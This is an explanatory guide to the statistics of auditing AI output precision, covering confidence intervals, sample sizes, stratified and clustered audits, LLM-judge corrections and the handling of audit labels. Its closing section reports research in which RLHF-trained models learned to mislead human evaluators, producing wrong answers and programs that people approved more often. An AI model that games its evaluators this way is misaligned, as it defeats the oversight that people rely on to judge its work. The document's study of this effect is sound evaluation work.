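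Coverage tends to improve with more labels, but unevenly. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 labels, the exact coverage is 95.2% if the true precision is 89.4%, but 91.1% if it is 89.3%. The number of correct items must be a whole number, so a tiny change in the true precision can move it outside the interval for one of the likelier counts. At a true precision of 99.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% with 591 labels, then drops to 79.2% with 592.

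With 40 labels and a precision of 50%, the formula's coverage is only 91.9%, even though the expected counts are 20 right items and 20 wrong ones. Textbooks often say that the formula is safe when both expected counts are at least five.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same problem in simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the textbook formula contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also contained it too rarely.

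### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval considers every possible precision P and keeps those that fit the sample. A value fits if the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that P implies, √(P(1 − P) / n). A precision of 70%, for example, implies a standard error of 10.2 points for 20 labels. The observed 90% is 1.95 standard errors away, so 70% only just fits. Solving for the two limits, with z = 1.96, gives:

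(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, the interval is 69.9% to 97.2%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the precision at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or more correct items, and its upper limit is the precision at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or fewer. The interval contains the true precision at least 95% of the time, whatever that precision is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

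The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It comes from a distribution of beliefs about the precision, which is updated with the labels. The distribution starts as Beta(½, ½), which favours no value strongly. After 18 right items and two wrong ones, it becomes Beta(18.5, 2.5), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

The last column shows the average coverage that Webber calculated for samples of 20, with the true value spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

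| Method | Interval for 18 of 20 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 76.9% to 103.1% | 85.1% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 95.3% |
| Jeffreys | 71.6% to 97.9% | 95.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 97.7% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they suggest the Agresti–Coull interval because it is easy to remember. It adds two right items and two wrong ones to the sample, then applies the textbook formula. For 18 right out of 20, that gives 68.4% to 98.2%. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wastefully wide unless someone needs guaranteed coverage. An auditor might need it if a contract set a minimum precision.

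Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Standard software calculates both, so the textbook formula is no easier to use. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a single precision figure.

### Audits that find no errors

If 20 out of 20 items are right, the useful question is how low the true precision could be. When a system's precision is P, the chance that n random items are all right is Pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a lower limit with 95% confidence:

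lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 items, the limit is 86.1%. When an audit of n items finds no errors, the rule of three approximates the highest plausible error rate as 3/n. An audit of 100 items with no errors therefore supports a precision of at least about 97%. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Consecutive right items needed |
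|---|---|
| At least 90% right | 29 |
| At least 95% right | 59 |
| At least 99% right | 299 |

These limits are one-sided, so the full 5% risk of error is the risk of overstating the precision. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for that error, so its lower limit is 83.2% when all 20 audited items are right, and a lower limit of 95% would require 72 items, all right, instead of 59.

A test that allows no errors will often fail a good system. A system that is right 97% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting 59 items in a row right, and even one that is right 99% of the time has a 55% chance. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, found the same weakness in legal searches. A zero-error test of the excluded documents, designed to rule out a recall below 70%, would usually fail a search unless its recall was above 94%. Auditors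 can allow one error if they plan for it and label more items. To claim at least 95% precision, they would need 93 labels with at most one error.

A single label can also reverse the result. Suppose a system's precision is exactly 95%, and reviewers mark 30% of the wrong items as right but never reject a right one. The chance that they report 59 right items in a row is then 12%, compared with 5% if they made no mistakes.

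### How many labels to collect

To plan an audit, auditors can turn the textbook formula around. For a margin of d on either side:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

A margin of five points takes about 138 labels if the precision is near 90%, and 382 if it is near 54%. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The textbook formula needs a guess at the precision, and 50% is the safest because it gives the largest sample, 385. The formula is adequate for planning a sample of this size, but the auditors should report a better interval, such as the Wilson interval. If 124 of 138 items are right, the Wilson interval runs from 83.7% to 93.9%.

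The population's size matters less than people tend to expect. If it contains N items, the finite-population correction reduces the sample to:

n / (1 + (n − 1) / N)

The finite population correction reduces the number of labels needed from 138 to 122 for the 1,000 promoted items, and from 382 to 368 for the pool of 10,000. It applies only to claims about the frozen list. Auditors who want to predict next month's precision should leave it out, because even labelling every item from September would not show exactly how the system will do in October.

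### An interval for a stratified audit

Suppose the auditors draw the proportional sample of 200 from the invented system and find 18 of 20 right in the top group, 42 of 60 in the middle group and 48 of 120 in the low group. Weighting by group size gives an estimated precision of 54%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 47.6% to 60.4%.

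The Wilson interval also works here if auditors replace n with the effective sample size, which is the size of the equivalent simple random sample. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* describes this extension. For the proportional sample, the effective size is 230 and the interval is 47.5% to 60.3%. The two methods nearly agree because the estimate is close to 50% and the sample is fairly large. They can differ much more near 0% or 100%. Franco, Little and colleagues (2019) warn in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* that the usual margin of error often falls short of its stated coverage when a proportion is small and the sample is moderate. The same problem arises when precision is near 100%, because the error rate is then a small proportion.

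When the sample from a stratum contains no errors, the usual formula gives that stratum a variance of zero, which makes the interval too narrow. In the earlier pool, 90% of the items are in a stratum that is 99% right and the other 10% are in one that is half right. Neyman allocation gives the cleaner stratum 128 of 200 labels, and there is a 28% chance that all 128 items are right. If half of the other 72 are right, the estimate is 95% and the usual interval is 93.8% to 96.2%. That interval doesn't account for possible errors in the cleaner stratum, where 128 items without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 2.3%.

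Simulation avoids this. For each stratum, a computer draws a plausible precision from the same distribution that gives the Jeffreys interval, then combines the draws using the strata's weights. After tens of thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. In the example, the interval runs from about 93% to 96%, so its lower limit is almost a percentage point lower than before.

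Other methods use formulas. Yan and Su, in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, extend the Wilson interval to strata. *Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compares several methods and reports the best coverage from computing an interval for each stratum, combining them, and rescaling the result.

Very small samples within strata cause the same problem more often. If 90% of the outputs in a stratum are right, three outputs drawn at random will all be right 73% of the time. Auditors who expect only a few labels for a stratum should merge it with a similar one before drawing the sample.

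### Items that come in clusters

The formulas so far assume that auditors drew items one at a time. It is often cheaper to draw clusters, for example by choosing 20 software projects at random and labelling ten bug reports from each. Reports from one project tend to be right or wrong together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

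Here m is the number of items per cluster, and ρ measures how alike items in the same cluster are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than items from different clusters, and 1 when they are identical. If ρ is 0.2 in the example, the design effect is 2.8, so 200 labels give about as much information as 71 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics questions from templates. Each simulated test contained 100 problems, but the number of templates varied. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in every case.

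| Templates × versions of each | Typical variation in score | Coverage of the ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

With ten templates, 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. The loss was this large because ρ was about 0.74, so a model that solved one version of a problem usually solved the others. The correlation within clusters is often weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was typically below 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

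Auditors can't reliably estimate an audit's design effect from its own data when it has few clusters. Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects from each sample of 40 tasks. The 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, since a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Widening the ordinary interval with a value of ρ from other data raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered mathematics tests. Auditors can therefore estimate ρ from an earlier audit.

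Bowyer and colleagues also found that, in small samples, intervals with the standard adjustment for clusters contain the true value less often than they should. A Bayesian model of the clusters did well, but the simulated data came from that same model, which favours it.

Auditors who draw individual items at random from the frozen list can estimate that list's precision without the design effect, even if some items share a project. They need the design effect to generalise to other projects.

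### Comparing two precision figures

Suppose auditors label a random 100 promoted items and find 90 right, then label a separate random 100 from the whole pool and find 54 right. The difference is 36 points. For independent samples, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two variances:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100) = 5.8 points

The textbook interval is therefore 24.6 to 47.4 points. Newcombe's method replaces the textbook margins with the distances from each estimate to its Wilson limits. The Wilson intervals are 82.6% to 94.5% for the promoted items and 44.3% to 63.4% for the pool. The difference is smallest when the first figure is near its lower limit and the second near its upper limit, so:

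lower limit = 36 − √((90 − 82.6)² + (63.4 − 54)²) = 24.0 points

upper limit = 36 + √((94.5 − 90)² + (54 − 44.3)²) = 46.7 points

Even the lower limit is far above zero, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

If the precision figures for promoted items and for the whole pool come from one stratified sample, they aren't independent, because the promoted items count towards both. In the invented system, promoted items make up a tenth of the pool, so the gap between the two figures equals 0.9 times the difference in precision between promoted and unpromoted items, two groups that don't overlap. In the proportional sample of 200, 90% of the promoted items and 50% of the unpromoted items are right, and the interval for the gap is roughly 23 to 49 points.

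An interval for the difference between two audits is more reliable than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. If one audit finds 135 of 150 outputs correct and another finds 120 of 150, the Wilson intervals are 84.2% to 93.8% and 72.9% to 85.6%, which overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference is 1.9 to 18.1 percentage points, which excludes zero.

Comparing two systems on the same questions can give a narrower interval, because a hard question affects both. Suppose one gets 90 out of 100 right and the other 80, with 11 questions that only the first gets right and one that only the second does. Treating the samples as independent gives an interval of about 0 to 20 points for the difference in accuracy. Calculating the difference question by question narrows it to about 3 to 17 points.

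### Why recall needs more labels

Recall is the estimated number of right items promoted divided by the estimated number of right items in the pool. In the invented system, recall is fairly easy to estimate because half of the unpromoted items are right. The proportional sample of 200 gives 16.7%, with an interval of roughly 14% to 19%.

The interval becomes much wider when right items are rare among those held back. Webber gives an example in which a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. The true recall is 25%. If auditors label 100 documents from each group, they should find about three relevant ones among those left behind, and each represents 1,000 documents. If they find one instead, the estimated recall is about 50%, and if they find six, it is about 14%. About 5% of the time they find none, and the estimate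 is 100%. The estimate is also biased, averaging 31% over many audits.

Dimm describes a simulation by Grossman and Cormack that tested a proposal by some lawyers to estimate recall from two random samples of 385 documents each. In the simulated collection, 1% of documents were responsive, so each sample contained only about four responsive documents. The estimates were off by 25 percentage points or more, though the lawyers had expected them to be mostly within five. To get that close, auditors need about 400 responsive documents, which would mean reading about 40,000 documents chosen at random.

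A fixed sample size can therefore be more than enough for one search and far too small for another. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives an example in which lawyers exclude 100,000 documents, sample 383 of them and find five responsive. The excluded set probably contains between 400 and 3,000 responsive documents. That range puts the lawyers' recall between 91% and 99% if they had already found 30,000 responsive documents, but between 57% and 91% if they had found only 4,000.

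Webber compared nine ways of calculating an interval for recall. The best one uses simulation: it draws a plausible number of relevant documents for each group, given the labels, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. In simulated legal searches, these intervals covered the true recall 95% of the time on average, compared with 86% for the usual normal approximation. They were still 28 percentage points wide on average, even with about 4,000 labels per simulated audit.

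One team in the 2009 TREC legal search task had an estimated recall of 77.8%. The normal approximation gave an interval of 48.5% to 107.0%, and the simulation gave 45.1% to 92.8%. Putting about 80% of the labels on the unretrieved documents keeps the recall interval close to its narrowest in a range of cases, but leaves fewer labels for measuring precision.

### Detecting a fall in precision

Auditors who repeat an audit every month usually want to know whether precision has dropped. Power is the chance that they will detect a drop of a given size. To have 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each audit needs about:

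n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in precision from 90% to 80% takes about 200 labels in each audit, and detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680. With 50 labels in each audit, the auditors would have only a 29% chance of detecting the fall to 80%, so finding no significant change would be weak evidence that precision had not fallen.

NELL's judges labelled only 100 beliefs per period, but precision fell so far that this was enough to show a decline. The drop from 90% to 71% has an interval of about 8 to 30 points. The interval for the next drop, from 71% to 57%, starts just above zero, so that drop is much less certain.

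### Stopping when the result looks good

The intervals above assume that auditors fixed the sample size in advance. If they instead recalculate the interval after every batch and stop when they like the result, they give chance several opportunities to mislead them. With large batches of equal size, the probability that at least one of the nominal 95% intervals misses the true value grows as follows:

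| Times the auditors check | Chance that at least one interval misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Repeating a zero-error test gives a system more chances to pass by luck. A system with a precision of exactly 95% has a 5% chance of passing the 59-item test once, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten tests on fresh samples.

Auditors can check early if they set the rules before they start and account for every check. Dimm designed such a test for recall, but the same calculation applies to any share that auditors estimate from a random sample. For deciding whether the precision of promoted items is above or below 90%, the limits are:

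| Items labelled so far | Reject if this many are right | Accept if this many are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 or fewer | 25 |
| 50 | 43 or fewer | 49 or more |
| 100 | 88 or fewer | 94 or more |
| 200 | 181 or fewer | 183 or more |
| 400 | 360 or fewer | 361 or more |

If the result falls between the limits, the auditors continue to the next row. The chance of accepting a system whose precision is below 85%, or rejecting one above 95%, is at most 2.5%. The test needs an average of 136 labels if the true precision is 90%, and 41 if it is 80%. It produces a decision but not an estimate of precision, so auditors who stop after 25 correct items should not report a precision of 100%.

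### Intervals that allow any number of checks

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. Auditors can therefore check the interval as often as they like and stop labeling for any reason.

One way to build a sequence is to divide the 5% risk among the checks. The auditors could allow a 2.5% risk of error at the first check, 0.83% at the second and, in general, 5% / (k(k + 1)) at the kth. These risks never add up to more than 5%, however many checks there are. The method is simple, but by the fifth check the interval is about 60% wider than an ordinary one.

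A more efficient method uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the precision is P, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the auditors can rule out P. They test each possible value of P this way, and the values they haven't ruled out form the interval.

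With one standard way of betting, the rule is short. After n labels with x right, the auditors keep every P for which:

chance of exactly x right out of n, if the precision is P > 0.05 / (n + 1)

For 90 right out of 100, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 77.2% to 97.1%, compared with 82.6% to 94.5% for Wilson. It is wider because it allows auditors to stop at any time, so those who can commit to a sample size in advance are better off with the Wilson interval. The sequence assumes that the auditors label items in random order and that the true precision stays the same. Its interval is unreliable if developers use the audit's labels to tune the system.

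## Add automatic judgements to a human audit

A language model can judge all 10,000 of the invented system's candidates for far less than people would charge. The model's errors can make its pass rate differ from the pool's precision, but auditors can estimate the difference and correct for it by having people label a random sample of the same candidates. They still need human labels, but sometimes fewer than they would without the model.

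### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Rogan and Gladen published the first method in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. As before, θ is the pool precision, and s and α are the shares of right and wrong items that the judge passes. The judge's pass rate q is then:

q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose the judge passes 66.7% of the pool, with s = 0.98 and α = 0.30. The corrected precision is (0.667 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30) = 0.367 / 0.68, or 54%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to language-model judges and estimates s and α from a calibration set of items that people also labelled.

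The formula divides by s − α, which measures how well the judge separates right items from wrong ones, so a mistake in α changes the answer more when the judge is weak. If α were really 0.35 in the example, the correct answer would be 50% instead of 54%. A weaker judge with s = 0.80 and α = 0.60 would pass 70.8% of the same pool. The formula again gives 54%, but if α were really 0.65, the correct answer would be 39%, so the same five-point mistake in α would cause an error almost four times as large.

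Choi and colleagues give the approximate variance when the judge labels M items and people supply n₁ right items and n₀ wrong ones for calibration:

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²α(1 − α)/n₀] / (s − α)²

Running the judge on more items shrinks only the first term, which reaches zero once the judge has been run on the whole pool. The other two terms depend on human labels. With 200 random labels from the invented pool, about 108 right and 92 wrong, the standard error is 3.4 points for the stronger judge and 15.7 points for the weaker one. Human labels alone give a standard error of 3.5 points, so the stronger judge barely helps and the weaker one makes the estimate much worse.

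When the judge rarely gives a positive verdict, a few calibration errors can greatly change the corrected estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers' remarks were similar, across 65,704 pairs. In its calibration set, the judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 others as similar, so α was 3.2%, with a Wilson interval of 1.1% to 9.0%. If the judge called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be 8.1%, but it would range from about 1% to 10% as α varied over that interval. If the judge called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula would give a negative rate, which the study replaces with zero.

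### Correcting by the average difference

The second method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate error rates. Auditors take the judge's average over all N items and add the average human-minus-judge difference over a random audit sample of n items. If f_i is the judge's label for item i and z_i is the human label:

estimated precision = (1/N) × Σ f_i + (1/n) × Σ (z_i − f_i)

The first sum covers the whole pool and the second covers the sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2023, but Kawano and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator.

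Suppose an automatic judge passes 71% of the pool. On 200 randomly chosen items, it passes 140 and people pass 108. The average difference is (108 − 140) / 200, or −16 points, so the estimate for the pool is 71 − 16 = 55%. The human labels alone would give 54%. The estimate is one point higher because the judge passes 71% of the pool but only 70% of the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few correct items.

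The estimate's precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose the judge passed 105 of the 108 right items and 35 of the 92 wrong ones. The table compares four ways of using the same 200 labels, treating the judge's pass rate on the pool as known.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Random human labels needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 54.0% | 3.5 points | 200 |
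| Error-rate correction | 55.7% | 4.2 points | 141 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 55.0% | 2.9 points | 302 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 54.7% | 2.7 points | 341 |

The error-rate correction does worst because it uses the human labels only to estimate s and α, and ignores that 54% of the sampled items were right. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. The main attraction of the error-rate correction, and also its main danger, is that auditors can reuse s and α from an earlier audit without labelling anything new.

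The tuned version decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimated precision = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share in pool − judge's share in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.7, which gives 54 + 0.7 × 1 = 54.7%. A useless judge should get a weight near zero, so in large samples it doesn't make the estimate worse, but with few labels, estimating λ adds some error.

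### What the method needs

The human labels must come from a random sample. Suppose auditors used the first judge, which passes 66.7% of the pool, but had people label only promoted items. The judge would pass about 91.2% of those items and people would pass 90%, a difference of −1.2 points. Adding that difference to the judge's 66.7% would give an estimate of 65.5% for the whole pool instead of 54%. Kawano and colleagues explain that the judge's errors on a selected sample don't represent its errors elsewhere, and that prediction-powered inference doesn't correct this. If auditors drew items with unequal but known probabilities, they can weight each item's difference between the human and judge labels by one over its inclusion probability.

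Developers also must not tune the judge on the audit's labels. If they adjusted its instructions until it matched all 200, the average difference would be zero, and the estimate would simply be the share of the pool that the judge passed. A judge that had only learned those 200 answers would still pass about 71% of the other outputs, so the estimate would be about 71%. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts either, because following them would also shrink the difference.

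Both corrections adjust the judge to match the human reviewers, so they also reproduce the reviewers' mistakes, such as passing wrong items.

For the stratified version, auditors calculate the estimate separately in each stratum and weight it by the stratum's share of the pool. Suppose the 200 items came from a proportional sample of the invented system's three confidence groups:

| Group | Judge's pass rate, whole group | Judge passes in sample | People pass in sample | Corrected precision |
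|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 92% | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 92.0% |
| Middle | 80% | 47 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 71.7% |
| Low | 63% | 75 of 120 | 48 of 120 | 40.5% |

The weighted total is 0.1 × 92.0% + 0.3 × 71.7% + 0.6 × 40.5% = 55%. It matches the earlier figure because a proportional sample already represents each group correctly. The table also shows that the judge is much too lenient in the low group, where it passes 75 items and people pass 48. Even so, stratifying reduces the variance by only about 4% here.

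### How many labels a judge saves

Choi and colleagues tested whether the error-rate correction saves labels on MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, the two tests they had used for their stratified audits. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairs on each test. Only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and none on MMMU-Pro, needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit of the same precision.

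The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where a direct audit would need 1.45 times as many human labels as an audit that used the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as a direct audit. High accuracy can be misleading here because GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore be 81% accurate but useless for the correction.

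These comparisons favour the judge because they assume unlimited free judgements and the best possible split of labels between right and wrong answers, although nobody knows which answers are right before labelling them. When Choi and colleagues added the cost of running the models, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

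However, the study didn't test prediction-powered inference, and the method makes a large difference. For that method, the useful measure of a judge is R², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones:

R² = (s − α)² × θ(1 − θ) / (q(1 − q))

When the judge has labelled far more items than people have, tuned prediction-powered inference needs about 1 − R² times as many human labels as a direct audit. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 had s = 0.844 and α = 0.402, and its accuracy of 70% implies that about 41% of the answers it judged were right. At these values, the error-rate correction would need about four times as many labels as a direct audit, while the tuned method would need about 20% fewer than a direct audit. The finding that no pair saved labels therefore depends partly on the correction used, not only on the judges.

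Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates larger savings. If R² is 0.70 and the judge reads 2,000 items, 65 human labels give as accurate an estimate as 200 would without the judge. Judging more items can't reduce the number of human labels below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.70). This result comes from a formula, and an R² of 0.70 requires close agreement with people. If half the items are right, the judge must agree with people about 92% of the time, with its errors evenly split. If auditors planned for 0.70 and the true value were 0.40, their 65 labels would be equivalent to only about 106.

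When R² is low, running the judge on more items saves very few human labels. With an R² of 0.1, matching an audit that uses 100 human labels and no judge takes 95 human labels if the judge scores 200 items and 92 if it scores 400.

Auditors can make further gains by restricting the judge's error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tested this on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. The restriction cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other judge-assisted methods, and by up to about 30% when they also stratified by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but the method introduced a small bias.

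### Sampling and correction use the same information

Auditors can also group outputs by the judge's scores before drawing the sample, then sample from each group. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much a later correction adds to this. They used three datasets of human preferences between chatbot responses, and answers from 19 systems that people had checked against cited evidence. They had all the human labels, but in their main comparisons they gave each method only a quarter of them.

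The table gives the average squared error after a fitted linear correction, divided by the error of the uncorrected human average from the same sampling design. It covers the preference datasets, and each range spans eight combinations of dataset and judge.

| Score groups used for sampling | Error with correction ÷ error without |
|---|---|
| One (no stratification by score) | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Five | 0.98 to 1.00 |
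| Ten | 0.99 to 1.01 |

Correction helped when the sampling ignored the scores, but added almost nothing when the sampling used ten score groups. Even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing all the human labels, gave a further reduction of only 1.00% to 5.27% across the preference datasets and the 19 systems. The scores were still valuable for guiding the sampling; for one question-answering system, sampling without score groups produced almost three times the squared error.

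The invented audit shows why the gains overlap. The judge passed 140 sampled items, of which 105 were right, and rejected 60, of which 3 were right. Treating its verdicts as two strata gives 0.71 × 105/140 + 0.29 × 3/60 = 54.7%, which equals the tuned estimate.

Auditors who can run the judge before drawing the sample should therefore start by sampling from score groups in proportion to their size and taking an ordinary weighted average. If the random sample already exists, they can apply the correction afterwards. They should also avoid making too many groups. In one case with 100 labels, Liu and colleagues found that five score groups within each of four task types gave a lower error than ten, which left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each.

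Adaptive designs need more care. Liu and colleagues tested one that reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with a design based on scores alone, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### When the judge shares the system's errors

Error rates from an earlier audit can go out of date if developers optimise the system against the judge. Suppose auditors measured the judge's α at 0.30. After further training, the system makes more convincing mistakes and α rises to 0.50, while s stays at 0.98 and the true precision stays at 54%. The judge's pass rate rises from 66.7% to 75.9%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives a precision of (0.759 − 0.30) / 0.68, or about 68%. The corrected precision therefore shows a false gain of about 14 points, compared with 9 points in the uncorrected pass rate.

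Prediction-powered inference with a fresh random sample would avoid this. People would pass about 54% of the new sample and the judge about 76%, so the difference of −22 points would bring the estimate back to 54%. But the judge would save fewer labels. Matching 200 random human labels would take about 138 instead of 98, because the judge's verdicts would now be less informative about which items are right.

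Shen and colleagues prove that if an estimate relies on fixed but wrong error rates, such as outdated ones, its variance shrinks towards zero as the samples grow, but its bias remains.

A judge's error rates can also change just because it is marking a different model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers to MMLU-Pro questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured s − α for each.

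| Subject | Judge | s − α on Gemma 3's answers | s − α on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, reusing one set of error rates for both models made the worse model look better, with high confidence. Reuse looks much safer for Gemma 4 in mathematics, but auditors can find that out only by labelling answers from both models. Gemma 3's biology answers may simply have been harder to judge, since Mistral Large showed a similar drop on them to Gemma 4's. The drop therefore isn't clear evidence that Gemma 4 shares Gemma 3's mistakes.

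In the extreme case, a judge misses every error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents handling transactions that flagged no defects in one batch, although human review confirmed 23. The error-rate correction cannot recover these defects, because when a judge passes everything, q is 1 and the corrected precision is (1 − α) / (s − α), which is at least 100% whenever s is above α. Prediction-powered inference would return the share that people passed in the random sample, so the estimate would still reflect the defects, but the judge would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

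Using the judge's scores to decide which answers people check can also direct them away from the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that assigned fewer labels to groups where the scores implied little uncertainty. It reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for another. The rule had cut the labels for that system's highest-scoring group from 25 to 5 because the scores were close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of the group's answers. Proportional allocation would have kept all 25 labels, which is a good reason to prefer it when the judge and the system may make the same mistakes.

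## Keep audit labels out of training and tuning

Developers can also use audit labels to find and fix a system's errors. But once they change the system in response to a set of labels, those labels no longer give a fair measure of its precision. Suppose auditors label 200 random items from the invented system's pool and find 92 wrong, and staff then correct those 92 items and nothing else. If the auditors score the same 200 items again, they will report a precision of 100%, although precision across the pool has risen only from 54% to 54.9%.

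### How labels reach the system

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Training data | Developers add the audited items to the data they train the system on. |
| Reward signals | Training rewards outputs that the reviewers approved, or that a model of the reviewers would approve. |
| Promotion thresholds | Developers move the confidence cut-off to wherever audited precision looks best. |
| Prompt edits | Developers rewrite the system's instructions after reading the audited errors. |
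| Choice among versions | Developers score several versions on the audit set and release the best. |
| Examples for an automatic judge | Developers put audited items in the judge's instructions, and the judge helps decide what to promote. |
| Selective repairs | Staff fix the audited errors but not similar errors elsewhere. |

A team that never trained on the audit labels may still have used them to edit a prompt or set a threshold. In their work on prompt search, Zhang and colleagues point out that once a search uses test items to compare prompts, those items help determine which prompt the developers report as well as measuring its performance. A score for each version is enough to produce a winner's curse, even if nobody sees an individual label.

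### Fitting the items and fitting the reviewers

A system can fit the audited items, as in the example of the 92 repairs. The old audit set then overstates the system's precision, but auditors can correct this by drawing a fresh random sample. If they drew 200 new items after the repairs, they would find about 55% of them right.

A system can also learn what the reviewers approve, including the wrong outputs they tend to pass. A fresh sample doesn't solve this if the same reviewers label it, because they will make the same mistakes on the new items.

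*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training one model to predict which outputs people will approve, then training another to produce outputs that the first scores highly. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge the program and could run their own tests.

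| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. If the invented system's reviewers changed as the programming evaluators did, but still passed 98% of correct items, its reported pool precision would rise from 67% to 75% while true precision stayed at 54%.

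Carelessness doesn't explain the programming result, because people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a person wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests people tried. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so people found them harder to read and relied more on tests.

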